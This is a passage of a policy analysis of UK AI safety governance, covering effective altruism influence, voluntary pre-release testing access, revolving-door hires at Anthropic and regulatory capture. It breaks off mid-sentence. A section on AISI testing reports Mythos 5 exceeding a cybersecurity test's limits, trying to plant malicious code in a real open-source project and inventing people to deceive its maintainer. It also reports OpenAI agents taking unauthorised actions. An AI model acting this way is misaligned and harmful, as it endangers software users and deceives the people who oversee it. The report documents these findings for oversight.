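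The grants to the Taskforce's partners support the second step well. The third needs more evidence than Orlowski gave, because people can want protection from both biased software and biological attacks. He also cited an estimate that effective altruists had spent about $500 million on AI, but we can't judge from the size of the sum whether the recipients were wrong.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation in the United States in 2025. According to Fortune (Roytburg, 2025), he claimed that Open Philanthropy had used "propaganda money" to fund a global campaign warning of godlike AI. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. Differences in politics, the press and the job market could explain much of that gap. The foundation replied that it supported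 nonpartisan work on both the risks and the benefits. Roytburg also quoted a defender of effective altruism who joked that he would like to see a cult that saved 50,000 lives a year. That is a reasonable answer to the word "cult", but saving lives has little bearing on how much the movement influences AI policy.

### Where the two arguments conflict

The Citizens used both arguments in the same briefing. The arguments are hard to combine because critics who make the diversion argument think fear of AI helps developers, while Sacks, who wanted few rules for the industry, complained that fear was holding it back.

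The industry's response to California's SB 1047 in 2024 is evidence against the view that rules against extreme risks mainly protect large companies from competition, since those companies would then have had reason to welcome the bill. It would have required the largest AI companies to document and review the safety of their most advanced models, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its sponsors. According to AI Now, large parts of the industry fought it hard. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic opposed it at first, then offered hedged support to the governor, who vetoed it. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, also gave about $1.5 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced models.

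Both groups of critics could be partly right. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons while bootleggers supported them for profit. A developer could likewise welcome the safety community's warnings as long as they led to voluntary testing, and oppose the same people when they asked for a law. AI Now's account fits this pattern. It would mean the companies used the movement's concern when it suited them, a weaker claim than that they created it.

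*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the effects of automated decisions, takes another middle position. It accepts that long-term risks deserve attention, but argues that effective altruism received "outsized resources" because it matched Silicon Valley's ambitions and ideology. The SB 1047 dispute suggests that they match only partly.

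### Replies from the government

Emran Mian of DSIT told MPs that the division between groups worried about present harms and those worried about extinction had been "massively oversold". He pointed out that the government had published a list of the civil society organisations at the summit, and that the companies also worked on bias. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he considered bias a safety risk and rejected the split between short-term and long-term problems.

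Clifford also described a demonstration from the summit in which researchers varied the clues they gave a model about a user's social class, and the model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class. The Frontier AI Taskforce prepared demonstrations on societal harm as well as on misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. This is good evidence that the organisers did not ignore present harms.

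Clifford acknowledged that the Bletchley summit had focused on catastrophic risk in particular, and that countries still disagreed about whether bias was a safety issue at all. The companies' testing agreement covered only the most extreme risks. The government discussed bias at some length, but that is not evidence that it treated bias and catastrophic risk equally.

Rumman Chowdhury's appointment to study social harms was another possible reply, but she stepped back too soon for us to learn much from it about the Taskforce's priorities. Hogarth announced her departure and Krueger's in the same report, which makes it harder to argue that the Institute was removing critics of present harms and keeping people from the movement. Societal impacts remained one of the Institute's four areas of testing.

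Hogarth's April 2023 article urging a slowdown is a good answer to the diversion argument, because he was asking leading developers to give up speed, which they valued. But someone who accepts the movement argument would see the article as proof that the government chose a believer to run its AI safety work.

Six months later Hogarth thanked an "emerging international network" of people who took the technology seriously. He wrote that some had been "spending their goodwill with company leaders" to promote the Taskforce's work. In this case the network seems to have used its influence on companies to help the government. Companies could also pass their views to the government through the same friendships, but Hogarth gives no example of that.

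### Can a warning help the company it criticises?

According to a social media post reproduced by The Daily Beast, Christiano put the chance of "doom" at 50 per cent once AI systems reach human level. OpenAI, his former employer, was trying to build such systems. Such a warning from an adviser to ministers would be bad publicity for most companies, but an investor might take it as a sign that the product was extraordinarily powerful, so it could conceivably help OpenAI raise money.

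The effect depends much more on what the adviser wants ministers to do. If every AI company had to pass a safety test costing £2 million, a company with annual revenue of £1 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on the test, and one with £10 million would spend 20 per cent. The large company might gain because it would lose a competitor. Most of that advantage would disappear if the rule applied only to the largest developers, as SB 1047 would have.

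Almost any proposal will help some company relative to another, and that alone is poor evidence of an adviser's loyalties. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter that called on developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, which had built GPT-4, would probably have lost the most, since its rivals could have spent the time catching up. One of those rivals was Google, a major donor to Bengio's institute, but the letter is weak evidence that he was serving Google, because Google would have had to stop at the same limit.

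Limits on open models are a harder case. They would hurt companies like Mistral and Stability AI, while closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little and might gain customers. An adviser could support such limits for good reasons, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. But if that adviser had ties to a closed developer, ministers would have reason to seek a second opinion from someone without them. The countries at Bletchley did not settle the question, and Clifford told MPs it would be one of the thorniest they faced.

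## Dependence on companies for access to their models

The Taskforce could not test an unreleased model without its developer's consent, and its successor, AISI, still cannot. A body that depends on consent has reason to keep developers happy, whoever works there, because a company that dislikes the results of one test can refuse the next. If Parliament had made access compulsory, most of this pressure would have disappeared, even with Hogarth and the former OpenAI and DeepMind employees still in their jobs.

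Companies can also come to depend on the tester. A developer may want a government's secret knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks, or the credibility of an outside check, and it loses both if it refuses to give access to its models.

### The promise of June 2023

Sunak announced the first promise of access at London Tech Week on 12 June 2023, saying that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. "Priority" access could mean a better connection to a model already on sale, and Sunak did not name any models or say what would happen if a test went badly.

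The contracts were still unfinished five months later. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that officials were negotiating "very complex documents" with the three companies, which had commercial secrets, intellectual property and security to protect. He described one term, "logging-free access", under which a company would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of its model. The government needed this because a tester who asks about a particular pathogen or a weakness in a network reveals what the state is worried about.

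The government had not asked for the model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. Clifford's principle was that officials should test a model in whatever form the public would get it. They would test a chatbot by conversing with it. If customers could fine-tune the model, testers should be able to as well, and if the developer planned to let anyone download it, testers needed the weights.

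That is a sensible rule for finding out what an ordinary criminal could do with a product. It works less well for judging the risk from theft, since someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards, and it gives little guidance on models that a company keeps for itself or for selected customers. Officials with the weights could also have run tests on government computers, where the developer could not watch them or cut off their access. But they would have had to protect an extremely valuable file from foreign spies, which is a decent reason not to ask for the weights.

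### Nine companies at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023 nine developers agreed to work with the governments of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea on testing their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. The developers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. China attended other sessions but not this one. Clifford said this was because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets, and because such intrusive testing required long-standing security cooperation.

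Dawn Butler asked Clifford whether the developers had agreed to give full access. He replied that they had agreed to whatever access was consistent with testing for extreme national security risks. He said the agreement was "not a law" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had joined in good faith. AISI also had no power over releases, so a company could release a model even after AISI found a dangerous ability in it.

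A voluntary promise is most likely to fail when competition between developers is fiercest, which was the situation Clifford expected in 2024.

### What personal acquaintance added

Clifford already knew the companies' leaders and believed he could open a channel between the companies and the government. Hogarth credited others with promoting the Taskforce's work to the companies. Such introductions may well have saved weeks in a project that had less than five months between the first promise and the summit.

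The timing limits how far the ties can explain the companies' promises. Sunak met the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May 2023, before Hogarth became chair. Clifford was already advising ministers and may have helped, but a prime minister can usually get a meeting with a chief executive without an introduction. The companies also had their own reasons to agree, since voluntary testing would probably cost them less than complying with a law. Seven of the nine companies at Bletchley had already promised the White House that outsiders would test their models.

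Knowing people at the companies was probably more useful afterwards, when officials had to turn a vague promise into a working arrangement. Someone who can ring a company's head of safety will hear early if its lawyers are unhappy, but the company can also use that channel to argue for a shorter test. Emran Mian told MPs that the government needed to "stay really close to the companies" and also to help "keep the pressure on them". Those aims conflict when a company refuses a request.

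### Slow progress, then deeper access

In its May 2024 progress report, the AI Safety Institute said it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since the Bletchley summit. It did not name the model or the companies.

The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers wanted to know more about the Institute's tests, how long they would take and what would happen if the Institute found a risk. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the Institute test a model before release, with Google DeepMind the exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

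The developers' questions were reasonable for any company with a launch date. Still, if Politico was right, two of the three companies that had promised access in June 2023 had not provided it before a release ten months later. A critic might attribute DeepMind's better record to personal ties, because its founders had invested in Clifford's firm. DeepMind is also based in London, which gave it more reason than its American rivals to stay on good terms with the British government.

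Access later became much deeper. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions that the public could not use, and internal security information. The researchers looked for ways round the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. The company benefited from the arrangement and would have had reason to continue it even if nobody there had known anyone at AISI.

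The government also signed memoranda of understanding with developers in 2025, including Anthropic in February and OpenAI in July. The memoranda did not oblige the companies to give access to their models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer of March 2026 that they provided "a framework for voluntary collaboration" on subjects such as innovation, safety and responsible development. Combining these subjects may increase the government's dependence, because ministers who want a company's technology and investment, as well as its models for testing, could lose more in a quarrel over a test. But ministers also have more to offer the company, because the government can be a very large customer.

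### The model that AISI did not get

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. News reports described this as the first time the company had done this. That description fits the recent period of regular testing better than early 2024.

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions on work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 generally, so AISI could presumably use it as any customer could. But AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1, and it missed the chance for access before launch, when a developer can most easily change a model's safeguards.

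Anthropic did not directly explain the decision. In its launch post, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), it said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible". But Anthropic had also restricted the previous version, Mythos 5, to selected US organisations, and AISI had been able to test that version.

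One possible reason was annoyance at AISI's report on 4 August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. It did so in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately switched on internet access for the test. In the worst case, the model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code.

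The timing fits, but AISI had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions, and OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in early September. Anthropic's pause on some outside cyber tests after the incident could have contributed, although the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations got access to Mythos 5.1.

A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic declined to comment, so the link to Mythos 5.1 is likely but unconfirmed.

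Anthropic had good reason to take such a request seriously. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government had barred non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had suspended both models for all users a day later. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

The White House then dropped its request to withhold models from AISI. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep testing models before release, and the Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" about access to the latest models, but he also warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" could not assume any outcome was permanent (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

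Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model's system card, the developer's report on how it was tested, has a section on testing by AISI. AISI therefore probably had access to the model before launch.

### Who had a hold over whom?

Personal ties did not guarantee the British government access to Anthropic's models. Hogarth had been an early investor in the company and Clifford had accepted a job there by that September, yet AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. It regained access after the British government lobbied the American one, so diplomacy seems to have mattered more than friendships with the company. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expects more such episodes because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

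There is some evidence that dependence made the British side more cautious. Geoffrey Irving had openly said that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs. The Financial Times reported that people in Whitehall were worried when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but the Cabinet Office said publicly only that AISI continued to "collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. That statement may reflect AISI's need for access to the next model, or ministers may have known that Washington was behind the decision and seen no point in blaming the company.

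AISI published unwelcome findings despite its dependence on companies. On 23 October, eleven days after Narayan's announcement, it released a detailed study of the summer's incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

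This was a fairly easy test of AISI's independence. Anthropic publishes unflattering research on its own models, and it released its own assessment of the incident on the same day. A finding that delayed a profitable launch would cost a developer far more. AISI often keeps its results private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever softened a finding.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the September decision that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). He wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory. A British law could require companies to have a model tested before selling it in Britain. Such a law would probably have covered Fable 5.1, but it would have had much less power over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered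 only to American organisations. If the US government forbade a test that British law required, an American company would probably obey the US government and, if necessary, stop selling in Britain.

Members of Parliament also depend on what companies agree to show them. In November 2026 a Commons committee asked Anthropic about redactions in a report on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, an evaluation group that had been a Taskforce partner under its old name, ARC Evals, wrote the report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to supply the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers to move faster (White, 2026). She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. She also wrote in the letter that Anthropic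 greatly valued its partnership with the British government, including its work with AISI.

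## Jobs at AI companies after government

By September 2026 Anthropic had hired two of the people most responsible for the British government's AI safety work in 2023. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the Taskforce, became a paid adviser to the company in 2025. Matt Clifford, who helped run the Bletchley summit for him, took a full-time job there a year later. Moving from government to a company it deals with, as they did, is called going through the outward revolving door.

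Critics worry that officials who hope for a job at an AI company may go easy on it while in office, and that officials who join one take inside knowledge and contacts with them. Either can happen without the other. An official who treated a developer fairly may still know what law ministers are drafting, and a ban on lobbying after officials leave does not address favours they have already done.

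### The business appointment rules

The British government has had rules on jobs after office since 1975. Under the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers*, an adviser considers whether the job could look like a reward for past favours, whether the former minister has sensitive information that would give the employer an unfair advantage, and whether the job raises any other public concern. The adviser weighs these risks against the public interest in letting people start a new career or return to an old one.

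The requirements depend on what sort of post the person held:

| Who is leaving | What the rules require | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Seek advice on any new job and follow it; normally no lobbying of government; Cabinet members normally wait three months | Two years |
| Officials at director general level and above, and equivalent special advisers | Apply for advice before taking any new post, paid or unpaid | Two years |
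| Other senior civil servants | Apply in certain cases, for example after official dealings with the employer | Two years |
| More junior civil servants | Apply in the same cases | One year |
| People whom ministers appointed directly | Keep official information confidential; no standard requirement to clear a later job | Confidentiality has no end date |

Under the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), direct appointees must tell the department about a new job only if they take it while still in post. The Institute for Government, a research organisation, gives Kate Bingham's position as chair of the Vaccine Taskforce as an example of a direct appointment. Ian Hogarth's post followed the same model, so he was probably a direct appointee too. Clifford probably was as well, both when he represented the Prime Minister at the summit and when he later advised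 Keir Starmer on AI.

Lighter rules make some sense for people whose jobs are short, usually unpaid and without executive power. But an unpaid adviser who works closely with the Prime Minister may learn as much about future policy as a director general, who would have to seek advice on every new job for two years after leaving.

Most AISI researchers would have to apply before joining a developer, provided they were civil servants. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* require an application from anyone who has seen commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors, and someone who has tested unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic has probably seen some. The department can impose a waiting period, ban certain kinds of work or advise against the job. However, it treats a return to a former profession as reducing the risk. That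 would help a researcher who came from a developer, even though a competitor's secrets are just as valuable to a returning employee as to a new one. The government publishes its advice only for senior civil servants, so most researchers' cases would not be public.

Until the government closed it on 13 October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and the most senior officials. Eric Pickles, its former chair, told MPs that it was "dead in the water, next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). Thomas-Symonds (2025), the Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that the Prime Minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards would take over ministers' cases, and the Civil Service Commission those of top officials and special advisers. The Commission would also audit departments' decisions about lower grades. The Prime Minister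 could ask a former minister who seriously broke the rules to repay any severance payment.

That penalty is small compared with what an AI company can pay. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a new standards watchdog, acknowledged that critics called the rules "toothless". Allott (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* that the commission wanted the government to consider penalties for employers as well as individuals, and to publish a register of serious breaches. The commission also warned that harsher rules could put talented people off public service. This is a particular concern for AISI, which already asks recruits from industry to take a large pay cut. In October the commission urged the government to speed up its standards reforms, including the regulation of lobbying.

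### Sunak's advisory role

Sunak asked ACOBA about a part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the committee replied a few weeks before it closed. He said he would give the company's leaders his views on economic and geopolitical trends, much as an internal think tank would. He would not advise on specific British policies or have any contact with the government. He would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife.

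ACOBA concluded in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) letter that nobody could reasonably see Sunak's job at Anthropic as a reward. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. He had never had a one-to-one meeting with the company, though he had met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a round table in May 2023 and might have met its staff at the summit. Sunak also told ACOBA that Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as Leader of the Opposition, which was months after he left Downing Street.

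This is good evidence against a deal made in office, but ACOBA put too much weight on the lack of decisions about Anthropic in particular. Sunak's government chose voluntary testing for the whole industry, and such a policy can suit a few companies very well without naming them. ACOBA itself accepted that people could see his policies as helpful to a company such as Anthropic. It did not mention the promise of access to models that he had announced in June 2023. That was a dealing with named companies, including Anthropic, although the companies were the ones making the promise. ACOBA relied on what Sunak, the Cabinet Office and Anthropic told it.

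ACOBA was more concerned about what Sunak could offer Anthropic now. Much of his information was probably out of date, because he had been out of office for 14 months, the government had changed and AI was moving quickly. But the committee thought it would be hard to show that all of it was. It also feared that the appointment would appear to give Anthropic unfair access to government while ministers were still deciding how to regulate AI. It said no safeguard could remove the impression of lobbying if Sunak made the first contact with officials on the company's behalf.

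ACOBA therefore set five conditions:

- He must never use privileged information from his time in office.
- He must not lobby the government for Anthropic or use his contacts there to help it.
- He must not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts relating to the government's work.
- He must keep to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid subjects that conflicted with his time as Prime Minister.
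- He must not start any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

Anthropic agreed in writing and said that other senior staff would deal with the British government. The first condition is permanent, but the others lasted for two years from the day Sunak left office, so they ended in July 2026, ten months after ACOBA's letter. Since then, the appointment rules would not have stopped him from lobbying for Anthropic, though a separate rule bans MPs from paid lobbying.

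### Clifford's job and his resignation from ARIA

Clifford had stopped advising Starmer in July 2025, but he was still in public office as chair of ARIA, the public research funder, when he accepted his job. ARIA was also one of Anthropic's customers.

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he intended to join the company. In August they agreed terms that would let him do both jobs. He would stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would prevent the company from exploiting what he learned at ARIA. McDonald, the science minister, later wrote that officials had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members. That code requires members to tell the department before they take another job. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019) refers members to their own body's rules on jobs they take after leaving.

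The appointment became public on 2 September. Clifford would be managing director for international affairs, leading Anthropic's work with governments outside North America. He said that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's effects, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish to have a say in those decisions. Anthropic told The Stack, a technology news site, that he would join a policy and global affairs team of 70 and help it maintain "productive relationships with governments in every region".

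Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. She described the job as "a global lobbying role" and said that Clifford's plan to stay at ARIA created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made and how they would protect commercially valuable information. She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to solve.

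Anthropic said Matt Clifford's new role would not conflict with his work at ARIA (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*). The company also said he had taken no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA and had no access to them, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. ARIA's executives handled those discussions behind an "ethical wall", a barrier that keeps information from someone with a conflict of interest, and used outside lawyers.

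Recusal deals reasonably well with ARIA's contract with Anthropic, but it works badly for the companies that ARIA funds. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) pointed out that Clifford, as ARIA's chair, could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. It counted at least four start-ups that Anthropic had bought in 2026, including the biotech firm Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million. ARIA would not know which companies Anthropic was considering, so Clifford might read a start-up's plans before anyone at ARIA realised there was a conflict.

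Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said nobody had asked him to go. Both accounts may be right, because a committee chair can make someone's position very difficult without asking them to resign.

Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. (openDemocracy reported six months, but McDonald and Clifford both gave the November date.) McDonald set the terms for this period in his letter of 18 September. Besides requiring the recusals and banning new partnerships, the terms barred Clifford from using his position to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile. He also had to tell officials if Anthropic's public positions seemed to clash with his duties,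 and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight.

These terms were stricter than the August ones as McDonald described them, although they had to last only two months. Officials may have realised that the earlier terms were too weak, or wanted to reassure MPs. McDonald said he was confident in the new arrangements but asked officials to find ways to strengthen the department's procedures. He summarised the August assessment without giving its reasoning, and did not answer Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal.

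McDonald's letter dealt only with ARIA. As late as July 2025, Clifford was also vice-chair of the advisory board of AISI, which tests Anthropic's models. McDonald did not mention when that role ended. By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have announced a new chair of ARIA.

### The critics' case about contacts

Clifford's resignation resolved the conflict at ARIA but did not address the complaint about what he could do for Anthropic. openDemocracy argued that British start-ups would now compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who had the phone number of every senior politician and official who mattered, and who had gained that access because he was supposed to champion those start-ups. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company can weaken the government's position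 when it later wants to argue for caution. The Next Web noted that nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper.

The Guardian also grouped his move with others, including those of George Osborne, who works for OpenAI, and Nick Clegg, who was at Meta until 2025. Both men had left government years before the Taskforce existed, though their cases may show that technology companies like to hire former politicians.

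Clifford's case lacks safeguards that the rules for senior officials provide. A director general who left in July 2025 would have needed advice on any new job until July 2027. The Cabinet Office also expects senior officials not to take an in-house lobbying role unless the employer clearly separates their work from lobbying. Anthropic gave this undertaking for Sunak but does not appear to have announced one for Clifford, whose job is to deal with governments. ARIA's temporary terms restricted what he did as its chair but did not limit whom he could contact for Anthropic afterwards.

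### What a later job says about earlier decisions

To infer from Clifford's job that he favoured Anthropic in 2023, one would have to believe that:

1. he could affect a decision that mattered to Anthropic;
2. he hoped at the time to work for Anthropic or a similar company;
3. this hope made the decision more favourable than it would otherwise have been.

For the job to be a reward, Anthropic must also have hired him partly because of that decision.

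Clifford had some influence in 2023 because he negotiated with the developers over testing. But there is no evidence that he was hoping for a job with one of them, and after the summit he went back to his own investment firm. McDonald gave the date officials learned of the Anthropic job, but not the date Clifford began discussing it with the company. The earlier date would help in judging his last months at ARIA, though it would probably reveal little about Bletchley.

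The offer also has an innocent explanation. Clifford knew governments and the AI business, which made him useful to Anthropic whatever he had done in 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thought there was a 10 per cent chance that he had favoured the company. If a past favour would have made Anthropic one and a half times as likely to hire him, news of the job should raise that estimate to about 14 per cent. If it would have made the company ten times as likely to hire him, the estimate should rise to about 53 per cent. One and a half times seems much closer to the truth, because plenty of companies would have wanted someone with his experience anyway.

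The gap of almost three years between the summit and the job makes a bargain even less likely. Anthropic was far smaller in 2023, and Clifford could not have relied on an informal promise of a job so far off. The Conservatives also lost power in that time, so any policy that helped Anthropic in 2023 would have lasted only if Labour ministers chose to keep it.

These points help Sunak more than Clifford. The election ended Sunak's access to government papers, but Clifford went on to work for Labour as Starmer's AI adviser, and he held that job when the government signed its memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025. There is no evidence that he was involved in the memorandum, but his new job was announced only 13 months after he stopped advising Starmer.

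An adviser may also hope to work in the industry without having a particular employer in mind. That would give him a reason to stay on good terms with every developer, even if none hired him until years later. This hope may have made little difference in Clifford's case, because he already had the same reason as an investor in AI start-ups.

The worry about contacts applies even if Clifford never did Anthropic a favour in government. People who worked together in 2023 still know one another, even as official secrets go out of date. Ollie Ilott and Jade Leung, for example, both worked at the original Taskforce and now hold senior AI posts in government, and both would probably take a call from Clifford.

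## Regulatory capture: did the ties change government decisions?

A former colleague or investor can get a company's view heard in government, but ministers may still decide against it. Some critics went further in 2023 and suggested that companies were getting the policies they wanted because of the people who ran and advised the Taskforce. Academics call such an outcome regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads public policy to consistently serve the industry it should oversee instead of the public.

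### From Stigler to a standard of proof

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. (He did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.) An industry with political power will often want a rule that keeps out new rivals rather than a cash subsidy, because the subsidy would attract newcomers to share it.

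One of his examples was American trucking in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A truck does the same damage to a road in either case, so the rule looks like a favour to the railways. The equivalent in AI would be a licence to train large models that OpenAI could easily obtain but a start-up could not.

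Later scholars often inferred capture simply from the fact that some company had gained from a rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought this far too easy, since almost every rule makes somebody better off. They define capture as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should:

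- set out what the public interest was, clearly enough for others to dispute it;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry deliberately sought the change, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive does not prove that someone acted on it. If neighbours heard a son quarrel with his father days before the father was murdered, the police would want to question the son, but no court should convict him on the quarrel alone.

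Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened instead of getting rules that hurt their rivals. The British government passed no licensing law or other barrier in 2023 that could have shut new companies out of AI, so any capture by AI developers would have worked by keeping regulation weak or absent.

Lobbying is an attempt to persuade, and it often fails. A minister who already dislikes regulation may honestly agree with a company and choose the policy it wants without having been influenced by it. In groupthink, officials come to share a view that nobody systematically challenges. Companies may benefit from groupthink, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition it counts as capture only if the companies deliberately caused it and it harmed the public.

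### Influence that nobody notices

The legal scholar James Kwak studied why American regulators so often sided with the banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Bribes and job offers did not seem to him a full explanation. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, described three other ways in which an industry can affect officials' judgement:

- Identity: officials trust people they see as members of their own group.
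- Status: they defer to people who seem richer, cleverer or more important.
- Relationships: they listen to people they meet socially.

Psychologists have found the first effect even among strangers sorted into groups at random, who give more money to members of their own group than to outsiders. Kwak also tells of an official from a large financial company's main regulator who said "No, I'm one of you" when an executive at the company mistook the official for a member of the new consumer protection agency.

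All three influences could have operated around the Taskforce. Some of its researchers had worked at the companies, Clifford was on first-name terms with their leaders, and Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Elon Musk on stage. But they did not all favour the companies. A researcher from a safety non-profit might have identified with people who wanted to slow the companies down, and Bengio's Turing Award gave him a status that few executives could match.

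Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody can prove cultural capture decided the outcome, because there are always several possible explanations for a person's beliefs. Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) wrote that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning that they have more causes than they need. This is a problem for critics of the Taskforce, who would struggle to prove capture, and also for its defenders, because a lack of proof is weaker evidence against capture when proof is hard to find.

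### What policy experts said about AI companies

Early in 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for these and other kinds of influence in AI policy for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They define capture as industry influence that produces an outcome against the public interest. They held 17 anonymous interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, and did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most of the experts were in the United States. Three interviews were with people from European civil society, and one was with an expert at a British think tank.

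| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: private meetings, dinners, events and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
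| Media capture: influence through the press | 7 |

The British expert said companies held workshops with policymakers that framed certain AI harms as the important ones. Other interviewees worried that the companies' own safety policies and their voluntary commitments to the White House would set the agenda for later laws. The UK government built on similar commitments at Bletchley.

Most of the experts interviewed feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three interviews covered attempts to use regulation against competitors, the danger Stigler emphasised. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI.

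The counts reflect which channels experts considered important, not how much any channel changed a decision. Before asking which channels mattered, the interviewer also showed people a table of possible ones, which may have prompted some answers. Still, the study includes a good example of specific evidence. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. No similar case, linking a named person and company to a clause that would have helped the company, has emerged from the British decisions of 2023.

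### A test for the decisions of 2023

To show that a tie to developers changed a British decision, a critic would need evidence that:

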